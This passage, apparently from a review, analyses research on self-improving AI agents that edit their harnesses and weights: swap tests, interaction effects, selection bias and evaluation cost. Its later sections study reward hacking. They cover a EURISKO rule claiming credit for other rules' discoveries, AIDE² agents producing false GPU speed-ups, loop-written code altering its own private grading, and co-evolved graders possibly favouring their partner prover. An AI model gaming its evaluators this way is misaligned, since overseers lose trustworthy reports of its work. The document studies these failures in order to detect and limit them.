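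On Polyglot, Evo² with an untrained editor scored about the same as its rivals. Training the editor added 16.3 points, and crossover accounts for the remaining 4.1. The test set seems to be small, since every Polyglot score in the paper is a multiple of 1/123, which fits 41 tasks attempted three times each. The lead over the best rival would then be eight tasks out of 41, which is still too large to attribute to chance. The paper gives a p-value of .001 for the effect of training.

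The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is weaker. The untrained editor was five points ahead of the best rival, so much of the lead probably comes from the search procedure. Training added 5.0 points, with a p-value of .086, so a gap this large would appear about one time in twelve if training made no difference. The main result is also lower than the trained editor's score in the separate experiment, so differences of a few points mean little on this benchmark.

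Comparing the trained editor with the untrained one is more informative than comparing it with the rivals, because the search procedure, the solver and the starting harnesses stay the same. The rivals had neither a trained editor nor the extra computing that training requires. But the comparison between editors still doesn't account for that computing. A fairer test of whether training is worthwhile would let the untrained editor search for longer, using as much extra computing as the training did. On LiveCodeBench, the finished harness used about 3,600 tokens per task, while the two closest rivals used 6,600 to 6,900.

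Xu and colleagues also tested each harness, unchanged, on the other two coding benchmarks. Evo²'s harness was the best in five of the six transfers, but the margins varied. The one evolved on LiveCodeBench solved 43 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 14 points more than the next best. The one evolved on Polyglot solved 21 percent of SWE-bench Verified, one point more than the next best, and scored one point below two rivals on LiveCodeBench. Much of the large gain on Polyglot is therefore probably specific to Polyglot.

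Another experiment used GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each as both editor and solver. Their weights stayed fixed, so this tested only the search procedure. With GPT-5-mini, Evo² scored 48.3 percent and SICA scored 24.4 percent. The abstract describes this as an improvement "from 24.4% to 48.3%", but the lower figure is not the agent's score before the search. With Haiku, Evo² scored 47.8 percent and the best other method scored 45.0 percent.

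Evo² reported the better result of its top two harnesses, while each rival submitted only its top-ranked one. With 60 test tasks and a success rate near 48 percent, the standard error is about 6.5 points. Choosing the better of two equally good harnesses would add up to 3.6 points on average, and less if their results are correlated. That could explain all of Evo²'s lead with Haiku, but only a small part of its 24-point lead with GPT-5-mini.

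### An editor that outdid its teacher

The Evo² experiments compare an untrained editor with a fully trained one, so they can't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two stages separately. Its editor, a 9-billion-parameter model, reads the failures from a batch of tasks attempted by a frozen solver of the same size, then writes one patch for the harness. The solver repeats the whole batch, including the tasks it had already solved, and the editor's reward is the average change in score.

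The editor first imitated about 1,000 edits written by GPT-5.5, then went through reinforcement learning on about 1,500 sets of failures. The solver's average success rate on three benchmarks depended on who wrote the patch:

| Editor | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.3 |
| 9B model after imitation only | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.5, the teacher | 47.9 |
| GLM-5.2, the best of six larger untrained models | 48.8 |
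| 9B model after imitation and reinforcement learning | 53.6 |

Imitation added about two points and reinforcement learning about seven more, which took the small editor well past its teacher. One likely reason is that the untrained models wrote patches without feedback on whether they worked. Shao and colleagues describe a patch from one large model that lowered the success rate, although its diagnosis looked plausible.

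These scores overstate how well every editor in the table performs, because each had read the solver's failures on the same tasks used to score it. In a stricter test, the trained editor saw ten failures per benchmark and wrote one patch, which the solver then used on 1,270 other tasks. The solver's success rate rose by 8.9 points. The trained editor also wrote patches for 20 other solver configurations without retraining, and all 20 improved, by about seven points on average. This kind of transfer differs from that in Evo², which moved finished harnesses between benchmarks. To keep improving, a loop needs an editor whose skill carries over to new problems.

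Such an editor may learn something fairly modest, judging by *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 9-billion-parameter editor adapts the harness to each task and can consult a playbook of edits that succeeded or failed in an earlier search. On a test of 50 software repairs, a single harness for all tasks scored 50.7 percent. An untrained editor with the playbook scored 50.0 percent, a trained editor without it scored 49.3, and a trained editor with it scored 64.0. Claude Opus 4.6, untrained but with the playbook, reached 61.3 percent, a difference of only one or two repairs. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the smaller model to make good use of notes that a larger model could already use. Evo² also trained a mid-sized model, so how much a frontier editor would gain is an open question.

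### Is a trained editor recursive?

Evo² has the kind of feedback path that recursive self-improvement requires. Better edits become training examples, the examples improve the editor, and the improved editor writes the next round of edits. But the editor rewrites only the solver's harness, not itself, and a better solver doesn't directly improve the editor. People wrote the training algorithm, the reward and the prompts for the two roles, and the loop doesn't change them.

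*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates two questions: whether what a system has learned makes it a better improver, and whether the better improver can improve itself. The results on Polyglot are good evidence that the answer to the first is yes. Evo² doesn't test the second, because the editor can influence its next version only through the data it produces.

Even the first result is uncommon. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets, a comparison the audit calls a swap test. Evo²'s comparison of trained and untrained editors is essentially a swap test.

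One successful swap test is not enough to support Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The strongest evidence for it would be gains that keep growing. Chen and colleagues call this compounding and would require a series of swap tests to show it. Suppose the researchers saved the editor before training and after each of three rounds, then gave all four versions the same harness and budget. If the versions gained 5, 10, 12 and 13 points, every round of training would have helped, but each by less than the one before. Gains of 5, 7, 10 and 15 points would be compounding, at least over three rounds. Evo² reports results only for the editor before training and at the end, and a single difference fits either pattern.

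The loop's progress also can't show whether the editor is improving. Gains may shrink even as the editor gets better, because the harness has few faults left, or grow with an unchanged editor, because it has reached a harness with easy faults. Chen and colleagues prove that if each state of the system always occurs with the same editor, no amount of data from ordinary runs can separate these explanations. Separating them requires running one editor from another editor's starting point. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that the improvements compared must be similar in size, because a fixed score can get easier to reach as a system approaches it, even if further improvements of the same size don't get easier.

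*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of a trained improver. Its system, SpecRSI, trains both the model that drafts edits and the model that decides what to test next. It rewards both for the result of a complete search, so an edit that lowers the score can still earn credit if it leads to something better. In a swap test, training the improver raised the gain from 5.7 to 6.9 points. Over rounds 2 to 20, gains totaled 42.1 points when training continued and 21.2 when the improver stayed frozen.

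Doubling the total is a substantial benefit, but it could happen without compounding. The averages are 2.2 and 1.1 points a round, so a constant advantage of 1.1 points a round would produce the same totals. Both averages are far below the gains in the swap test. The two experiments used different set-ups, but the gap suggests that the gains per round shrank, as they did in MetaRSI-v1.

In *RSI-Env* (2026), a system improved its harness and then used the new harness to train its own model on 48 examples it had written. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 82.0 to 85.0 percent after the harness change and to 88.0 percent after the training. To find out whether the new harness made the training any easier, the researchers would have to let the original system attempt the training too.

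Harness-R1 provides limited evidence about what happens as the solver improves. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the solver directly, which raised its average to 59.2 percent, and then trained a new editor for it. The new editor added 5.0 points, compared with the 9.3 points the first editor added to the weaker solver. They leave repeated rounds of alternating solver and editor training to future work.

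## Telling which change helped

When a loop has changed both the harness and the weights, its final score can't show which change was responsible. That takes four scores, one for each combination of old and new parts. *SIA*, for example, has no score for training alone. In an invented example, researchers test all four versions of a system on the same held-out tasks:

| | Old weights | New weights |
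|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 40 | 48 |
| New harness | 50 | 65 |

The new harness alone adds 10 points and training alone adds 8. If the gains simply added up, the system with both changes would score 58. It scores 65, and the difference is called the interaction:

65 − 50 − 48 + 40 = 7 points

Put another way, training is worth 8 points in the old harness and 15 in the new one.

If the interaction is positive, each change helps more when the other is in place, so a loop that tests changes one at a time may reject some that it should keep. If it is zero, two teams can work separately and expect their gains to add up. A negative interaction usually means the two changes fix some of the same faults. If the final score were 52, training would add only 2 points to the new harness's score and might not be worth its cost. Scores near 100 percent also lower the interaction, because there is little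 left to gain.

The interaction is harder to measure than any single score because it combines the errors of all four. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points, so an interaction of 7 points could well be due to chance. Using the same tasks for all four versions helps because an unusually hard set lowers every score, and much of that shift cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

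### Measured interactions

Researchers combined the two kinds of change before harness loops existed. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tested a method called BetterTogether, which alternates fine-tuning with an automatic search for worked examples to put in the prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Neither | Prompts only | Weights only | Prompts, then weights | Weights, then prompts |
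|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 26.0 | 57.3 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 66.7 |

On HotPotQA, optimising the prompts and then the weights beat either change alone, even though the interaction was −3.2 points, meaning that the combined gain was 3.2 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. With a Llama 3 model on Iris, training first and then optimising the prompts scored 78.7 percent, slightly worse than the 79.3 percent from optimising the prompts alone. The interaction there was +10.1 points, but only because training alone had lowered the score.

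On Iris, the order of prompt optimisation and fine-tuning changed accuracy by 36 points, or 18 of the 50 test flowers. Fine-tuning after prompt optimisation erased nearly all of the earlier gain. The training data paired each answer with the plain prompt, so the model may have learned to answer without the worked examples it was then given. Optimising the prompts again brought accuracy back up to 52.7 percent. Such large effects may be specific to Iris. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) repeated the comparison on GSM8K with a newer model and three prompt optimisers, and training the weights first changed accuracy by +1.6, −1.8 and +0.1 points.

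*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest positive interaction for complete harnesses. Its loop trains the model briefly in the current harness, searches for a better harness for the updated model, and repeats. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.4 percent with harness edits alone, 15.4 percent with training alone and 24.8 percent with both. The model started at about zero, so combining the two changes added roughly 9 points beyond the sum of their separate gains.

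The untrained model ran out of space on 96 percent of its answers, and no harness edit could stop it from rambling. After a little training, harness edits began to work. A search using 4,608 attempts then raised the share of answers with a readable final result from 0.8 to 4.4 percent, while a search ten times as long on the untrained model reached only 0.6 percent. The nine-point difference in test scores amounts to between five and six problems, and Kim and colleagues report each method's best test score from the whole run, so some of the difference may be luck.

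They also tested doing all the training before the whole harness search, an order that SIA avoided. This scored 15.6 percent on mathematics, barely better than training alone. On a question-answering task it scored 43.0 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for short alternating phases. A long phase fits the model or the harness closely to a version of the other that is about to change.

*JoMoHa* (2026) trains both the solver and the editor, and reports scores of 97.0 percent for the joint system, 89.5 percent for changing only the weights and 80.5 percent for changing only the harness. The joint gain is larger than the sum of the two separate gains only if the original system scored above 73.0 percent.

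A fair comparison has to account for budgets as well as scores. *VACE* (2026) compares an unchanged agent with harness-only, training-only and joint versions, and sets separate limits on training and harness proposals. The joint versions can use both allowances, so their total budget is larger. Giving a training-only run the harness budget as well would show whether changing the harness helps more than extra training.

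### Weights that fit one harness

Changes to the model and the harness interact because training teaches a model to work through a particular harness. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model to operate simple web pages, then reversed the order of the fields in each page's text description. The information, the available actions and the correct choices stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent. Showing the menu of actions as a list did not lower the success rate, but reassigning the action codes cut it to between 57 and 68 percent.

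They describe a system's performance J as

J = C − M

C is the ceiling, the best performance that any weights could achieve in the harness. M is the mismatch, the performance the current weights lose by choosing worse actions. Training can reduce only M, whereas a new harness changes both terms. A loop that tests harnesses with frozen weights may therefore reject one with a higher ceiling because the model hasn't yet learned to use it.

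This happened when a new harness let the model make two clicks in one step. Success dropped at first, but after further training the model did better than one given the same amount of extra training in the old harness. Mu and colleagues then retrained the model with nine harness changes that had failed the frozen test. All seven that raised the ceiling outperformed the original system, and the two that lowered it gained nothing. The invoice harness that asked for a list of line items would be a similar case. Mu and colleagues could calculate the ceiling exactly because their tasks were small, but this isn't possible for a real coding agent.

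Training can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. Suppose the invoice harness reads every total twice because the model used to drop digits. Once training fixes that, the second reading only uses extra compute. Whether a gain moves from the harness into the weights depends on the training method. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* reports that fine-tuning a model on its best traces from an evolved harness can move the gain into the weights. When reinforcement learning kept the evolved rules in the prompt, however, the knowledge stayed in the harness, so removing the rules would lose it.

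To find parts that don't help, researchers have to remove parts one at a time. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that three parts of a harness for a 9-billion-parameter model could be removed without a measurable loss. Those parts may never have helped, so this isn't evidence that training made them obsolete. Removals also need to be tested on held-out tasks. For a 4-billion-parameter model, deleting a check that ran before the agent could finish didn't lower the score on development tasks but lowered it by 7.7 points on held-out ones.

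Commercial models get replaced every few months, which tests harnesses in the same way. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, evolved two harnesses for Gemini 3.8 Flash and moved them unchanged to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. On 40 held-out software repairs, the success rates in percent were:

| Harness | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
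| Original | 5.0 | 10.0 | – |
| Edited one module at a time, with validation | 40.0 | 37.5 | −7.5 |
| Rewritten freely | 42.5 | 30.0 | −17.5 |

Both harnesses still helped the newer model a great deal, but less than they helped the model they were built for. The free rewrite allowed 28 turns without shortening the history, and Argon's longer reasoning made the resulting overload worse. A difference of 7.5 points is only three tasks, so the evidence of a poor fit is much stronger for the free rewrite.

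In other studies, the effect of moving a harness to a different model varied widely. A harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by 0.3 points on coding and 6.4 on office work, according to *Harness^2* (2026). In *MemoHarness* (2026), one harness improved every model it was tried on, by an average of 9.8 points. But in *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered another's success rate by 12.2 points. The effect may depend on which errors the harness repairs. *VERSE* (2026) found that repairs for errors many models make, such as badly quoted shell commands, carried over to other models, while repairs for one model's habits did not.

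### The best of a hundred useless edits

None of these comparisons works if luck has inflated some of the scores. Suppose a loop tries 100 edits that have no effect, and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring edit will look about 2.5 points better than no edit.

A standard deviation of one point is optimistic for a small test. Suppose each useless edit changes the result on one invoice in ten, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a new error. With fifty invoices, the standard deviation of the change in score is about 4.5 points, and the best of 100 such edits will appear to gain about 11 points.

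Real edits differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result from statistics to estimate how much:

genuine share = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the edits' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected real part of an edit's measured advantage over the average edit is then one fifth. The best of 16 edits will look about 4 points better than the average edit but will really be only about 0.8 points better.

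Averaging repeated runs reduces the error. Four independent runs halve the standard deviation, so the best of the 100 useless edits would look 1.25 points better instead of 2.5. Keeping the best of the repeats, as the agents in InnovationEval did, increases the error. Averaging also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, because every run uses the same ones. Correcting for that requires testing the winning edit on held-out tasks. A useless edit has an expected gain of zero on those tasks, provided the researchers don't average in its original score.

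Hu and Tang measured how far a loop's own score overstates its accuracy on held-out tasks when small language models rewrite their own instructions. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose edits, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment that started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

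Stricter rules for accepting edits did not improve results over whole runs, because they also excluded useful edits. A small audit, which tested the first and latest instructions on 64 unused tasks, removed the average bias in the reported gains and took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so an audit of this size can be used to detect a false gain of 15 points but not to confirm a real gain of 3. These experiments changed only the instructions, and results from agents that run for hours probably vary more from run to run.

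In a joint loop, a harness that scores well by chance can do further damage because the model then trains in it. When Kim and colleagues allowed only two rounds of harness search per cycle on mathematics, the loop accepted such a harness, the model adapted to it, and the run became so unstable that they stopped it.

### The price of checking

Halving the measurement error takes four times as many runs, so careful checking takes a lot of compute. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens agents use to improve themselves while working through a series of tasks. The "tax" includes the tokens used to find, write and test all updates, even rejected ones. The experiment used two models, 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks, and recorded each result before the agent could learn from it.

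The simplest method kept one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revised the note in light of its failures and used the new version without testing it. The success rates below are averages over the four combinations of model and task set, and the token counts are totals:

| Method | Success (%) | Total tokens (millions) | Share of the tax spent on testing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
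| No learning | 54.5 | 932 | – |
| Single note | 59.2 | 951 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1 | 2,553 | 74.8 |
| EvoSkill (searches for reusable skills) | 55.4 | 3,036 | 78.1 |
| RRSI (edits the harness under limits) | 54.9 | 2,727 | 93.6 |

Testing accounts for roughly 75 to 94 percent of improvement tokens, and about 48 to 61 percent of all tokens the agents used, including those for the tasks themselves. Much of this testing brought no benefit. On one set of tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions and 182 million on the tasks. More than half of Meta-Harness's improvement tokens went to versions that no later task used.

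The note's lead in accuracy is less certain than its lead in cost, because each method was run only once on each combination. The set-up also put the more elaborate methods at a disadvantage. Meta-Harness had one round of search per update and judged each candidate on two or four tasks, far too few to tell a good edit from a lucky one.

The result could also change over a longer series of tasks. On one set of 89 tasks, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, then 30 million fewer than the note to do the tasks. If the search had stopped there and the saving had continued at the same rate, it would have offset the tokens used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks. Shah and Kathrotia report that their validated harness took fewer than 100 tasks to save as many tokens as its search had used, but they compared it with a starting harness that wasted most of its tokens.

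The money could instead go to more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with independent attempts, allowing each five attempts per task on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without access to the tests, three models averaged 68.2 percent on a single attempt and 72.3 percent when they chose the best of five, while harness evolution scored 67.4 percent. When the tests could be used to identify a successful attempt, five independent attempts solved 82.0 percent of the tasks, and the five attempts made during harness evolution solved 79.0 percent.

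Evolving the harness could still be more useful than making extra attempts if it helped with new tasks, because extra attempts must be repeated for each task. On 34 held-out tasks, however, the average was 63.2 percent both before and after harness evolution. The search ran for only five rounds, while Lee and colleagues typically ran 20.

Harness editing did much better on unfamiliar video games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must discover. With a limit of 2,000 actions, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness during play and 43.3 when the harness was fixed. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the room for improvement and the detailed feedback that games provide. The agent wrote tools for comparing successive frames and marking routes, which helped it solve some games that retrying alone had not.

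## When a loop games its own score

When a good test score is due to luck, running the test again will usually expose it. But an evaluator can also be wrong in the same way every time, and then repeating the test doesn't help. Write the score as

V = U + E

where U is the quality the designers care about and E is the evaluator's consistent error. A loop chooses its edits by V alone, so it keeps an edit that raises E as readily as one that raises U. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

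The problem is as old as self-improving programs. One of EURISKO's rules earned close to the highest usefulness rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries, according to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a history on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

Score gaming tends to get worse with more optimisation. Chen and colleagues report in their July 2026 survey that, with a learned evaluator, true quality rises with the score at first, then falls while the score keeps rising. A likely reason is that the easy real improvements run out, so exploiting the evaluator's errors becomes the easiest way to gain points.

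### Two optimisers and one evaluator

A loop that changes both the harness and the weights has two optimisers working on the same score. *SIA* lists this among its limitations and calls it "coupled co-evolutionary Goodhart". The harness editor searches for harnesses in which the current model scores well, and training then fits the model to attempts made in those harnesses. Each optimiser therefore shapes the data the other learns from, and neither accounts for how the other reached its result.

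Suppose the fifty test invoices all happen to be simple bills, on which the amount due is the largest figure on the page. The editor has the harness sort the figures from largest to smallest before the model sees them, and the count rises from 31 to 36. Training in this harness then teaches the model to return the first figure without reading the labels, and the count rises to 47. The four combinations score as follows:

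| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 31 | 6 |
| New harness | 36 | 47 |

The interaction is 47 − 36 − 6 + 31 = 36 invoices, so the two changes do reinforce each other, but only because both exploit the same peculiarity of the test. On an invoice with a deposit already paid, the amount due is smaller than the total, and the system with both changes gets it wrong every time. With the old weights, the model still read the labels.

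The loop is also unlikely to correct itself. If the editor removes the sorting, the count drops to 6, so the editor restores it. If training continues, nearly every attempt already succeeds, so training does little to make the model start reading labels again. *SIA* calls this kind of state a Nash equilibrium, in which neither optimiser can gain by changing only its own half. A pair in this state can score very well and still fail when someone replaces the model or edits the harness.

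*SIA* argues this without measuring it. Its own loop switched only once from harness edits to training, so it may never have reached such a state. The dependence is realistic, though, because the web agent that Mu and colleagues trained usually failed when they reversed the order of the fields.

### AIDE² and the hidden grade

One precaution is to choose between agents by a score they never see. The company Weco AI built this into AIDE², a loop in which one research agent rewrites another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent edits the code for a task, sees a public score after each attempt, and submits one solution when its budget runs out. The outer loop scores that solution on private data and averages the results over T tasks:

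g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r<sub>t</sub><sup>priv</sup>(x̂<sub>t</sub>)

Here x̂<sub>t</sub> is the solution that agent a submitted for task t, and r<sub>t</sub><sup>priv</sup> is its private score. The outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. The rewrite replaces the best agent only if it raises g.

Suppose an agent tries 200 programs and submits one that has a public score of 0.95 only because it was fitted to the public cases. If the program's private score is 0.60, the agent receives 0.60. The outer loop therefore favours agents that are good at telling real progress from overfitting.

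In an eight-day run without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while AIDE<sub>human</sub>, a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

The agent the run started with always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent, AIDE<sub>85</sub>, divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every fifth step it applies a different strategy to its best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, leaving more of the budget for new attempts.

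Since the loop used g to choose among 100 agents, g is not a held-out test of the outcome. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | AIDE<sub>85</sub> | AIDE<sub>human</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
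| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

AIDE<sub>85</sub> beat the starting agent on all four evaluations, so the improvement is real. Its lead over the human-engineered agent, AIDE<sub>human</sub>, is less general. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the gap is about one standard error or less, and the weather result comes from one task and three runs. The lead is clearest on ALE-Bench, where AIDE<sub>human</sub> was no better than the stripped-down starting agent after two years of engineering.

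### False speed-ups

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task the loop had not used. The agents had to speed up GPU programs, which a benchmark timed in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in the training of real models, in 38 combinations. They counted a speed-up as false if less than half of it remained during training or if the program crashed. The rate of false speed-ups was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for both an agent from the middle of the run and AIDE<sub>human</sub>, and 32 percent for AIDE<sub>85</sub>.

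These figures correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations, so the final agent beat the human-engineered one by only three combinations. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account of Weco's July announcement, reports a similar fall, from 63 to 34 percent. In both sets of figures, about a third of the final agent's speed-ups were still false.

The Chinese writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 writes in a 2026 overview, *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, that hidden tests and private scoring work better than instructions not to cheat. This is plausible, but the AIDE² results don't show whether it's true, because the final agent's prompts include a reminder that solutions are scored on private data, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites lowered the rate. Testing the claim would require a second run in which the outer loop selected agents by their public scores.

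One of the agent's apparent safeguards was a rule that penalised suspiciously high scores. The rule never affected which candidate the agent submitted, because it left the order of the candidates unchanged.

Another patch in AIDE<sub>85</sub> prevents a scoring failure on one task, where the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch also raises the grade by turning a crash into partial credit, so it may account for some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778. The patch also shows that code written by the loop could change how the loop's own private score was calculated. This change was beneficial, but a harmful one might have been accepted for the same reason.

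### What Weco claims

Weco grades self-improvement in levels. Noqta reports that Weco claims Level 1, "Net Positive", which requires sustained improvement that beats a fair human baseline on a fixed budget and carries over to new tasks. Weco does not claim Level 2, "Ignition", at which the improved agent is also better at making improvements. In Weco's swap test, an agent from the middle of the run finished with almost the same performance as AIDE<sub>human</sub>. It reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE<sub>human</sub>, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

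Even the Level 1 comparison of eight days with two years overstates the loop's advantage, because the eight days built on the two years. The starting agent was a simplified version of Weco's earlier design, and AIDE<sub>human</sub> itself wrote the rewrites.

### Evaluators in order of reliability

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can trust them, from formal proof down to a model's opinion of its own work:

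| Evaluator | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks each step of a proof | The proved statement may not be the one people needed |
| Execution | Software tests, timings, benchmarks | Code can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A language model that grades essays | The judge has limits and biases that a loop can exploit |
| The model's own opinion | Confidence, or agreement between its answers | The model can be confidently wrong |

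They find that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from loops near the top of this order, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. But the most reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks. A proof checker can't be used to assess whether a legal memo is persuasive, and the false speed-ups show that even a correct timing can mislead if it is measured under the wrong conditions.

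Learned judges agree with people about 80 percent of the time in a well-known comparison that the survey cites. That may be good enough to compare two finished systems, but a loop uses the judge repeatedly. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a worthless edit one time in five. If the loop proposes 20 worthless edits and the errors are independent, the judge will approve about four of them and has about a 1 percent chance of rejecting all 20.

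A model's assessment of its own work is weaker still. In one experiment in the survey, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent, so the models were mostly rewording their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make them add new information again.

### Four ways to fail

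One of the four failure modes the survey describes is the self-confirming loop, in which a model judges its own answers, so its judgments repeat the mistakes in those answers. If confidence is the reward and the invoice reader is 95 percent confident that "1.240,00" means 1.24, training will make the error more frequent.

Collapse affects loops that train on their own output, because rare cases disappear from the data. Suppose 2 percent of a firm's invoices are handwritten, and each round trains a new model on 50 invoices that the previous model made up. Even if the previous model generates handwritten invoices at the correct 2 percent rate, a round has a 36 percent chance of containing none. The next model then has no handwritten examples to learn from and may permanently stop producing them. Mixing in real data prevents this, but Chen and colleagues say that nobody has established how little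 is enough.

The third failure mode, diversity collapse, occurs when a loop also generates its own practice tasks and settles on a narrow set that reliably earns rewards. The solver keeps succeeding at these tasks but learns little from them.

The survey calls the fourth failure "frame lock-in". A loop can have a reliable evaluator and varied data and still work towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. If the firm's suppliers all switch to electronic invoices, the loop may keep getting better at reading scans. The other three failures leave signs in data the loop already records, such as a shrinking variety of outputs, but somebody has to look at the goal from outside the loop to notice this one.

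### Letting the evaluator evolve

A fixed evaluator also stops being useful once every candidate does well on it, and for some tasks, such as writing a research paper, there is no ready-made test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and divides its search into epochs:

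1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every agent until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with a recorded decision to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the new one rescores old agents as the search returns to them.

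The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of its plausible range. An evaluator that judged 40 of 50 examples correctly gets about 0.69, while one that judged 9 of 10 correctly gets about 0.64, so a short lucky streak isn't enough for an evaluator to take over.

Erasing the old scores was essential. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. They limit the amount of rescoring by making each epoch longer than the last. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, a run of 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 rescorings, whereas rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about half a million.

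On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. Its best agent solved 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks, against 75.0 percent for a search with a fixed evaluator. The evolved agents' scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the test may contain only 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks. On Polyglot, the new system scored 71.7 percent against 69.9 percent and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. The saving is plausible because a review takes far less computing than an agent's attempt at a whole task.

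The largest gain was in writing papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8 percent of those from the fixed-evaluator search. The evolved writer still leads without the team's own reviewer. But the reviewers hardly agreed with each other. One accepted 5 percent of that writer's papers and another accepted 86 percent. No person judged the papers, so the writer may have become better at research writing or only better at satisfying AI reviewers.

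The proof-writing results may be an example of the coupled problem that *SIA* describes. When the panel included the team's own evolved grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The evolved grader must therefore have given the prover it evolved with about 4.9 points, roughly 0.9 more than the other graders did, while scoring the human-designed prover about the same as they did. The sample is small, and the evolved grader may have recognised real merit, but the same pattern would appear if the prover and grader shared a blind spot.

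Iacob and colleagues found and corrected one bias. An earlier reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. They rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the earlier one had accepted, and the final reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates while staying 80 percent accurate on the anchor. Similar rates could still be wrong, however, because the AI-written papers may differ in quality from the human-written ones.

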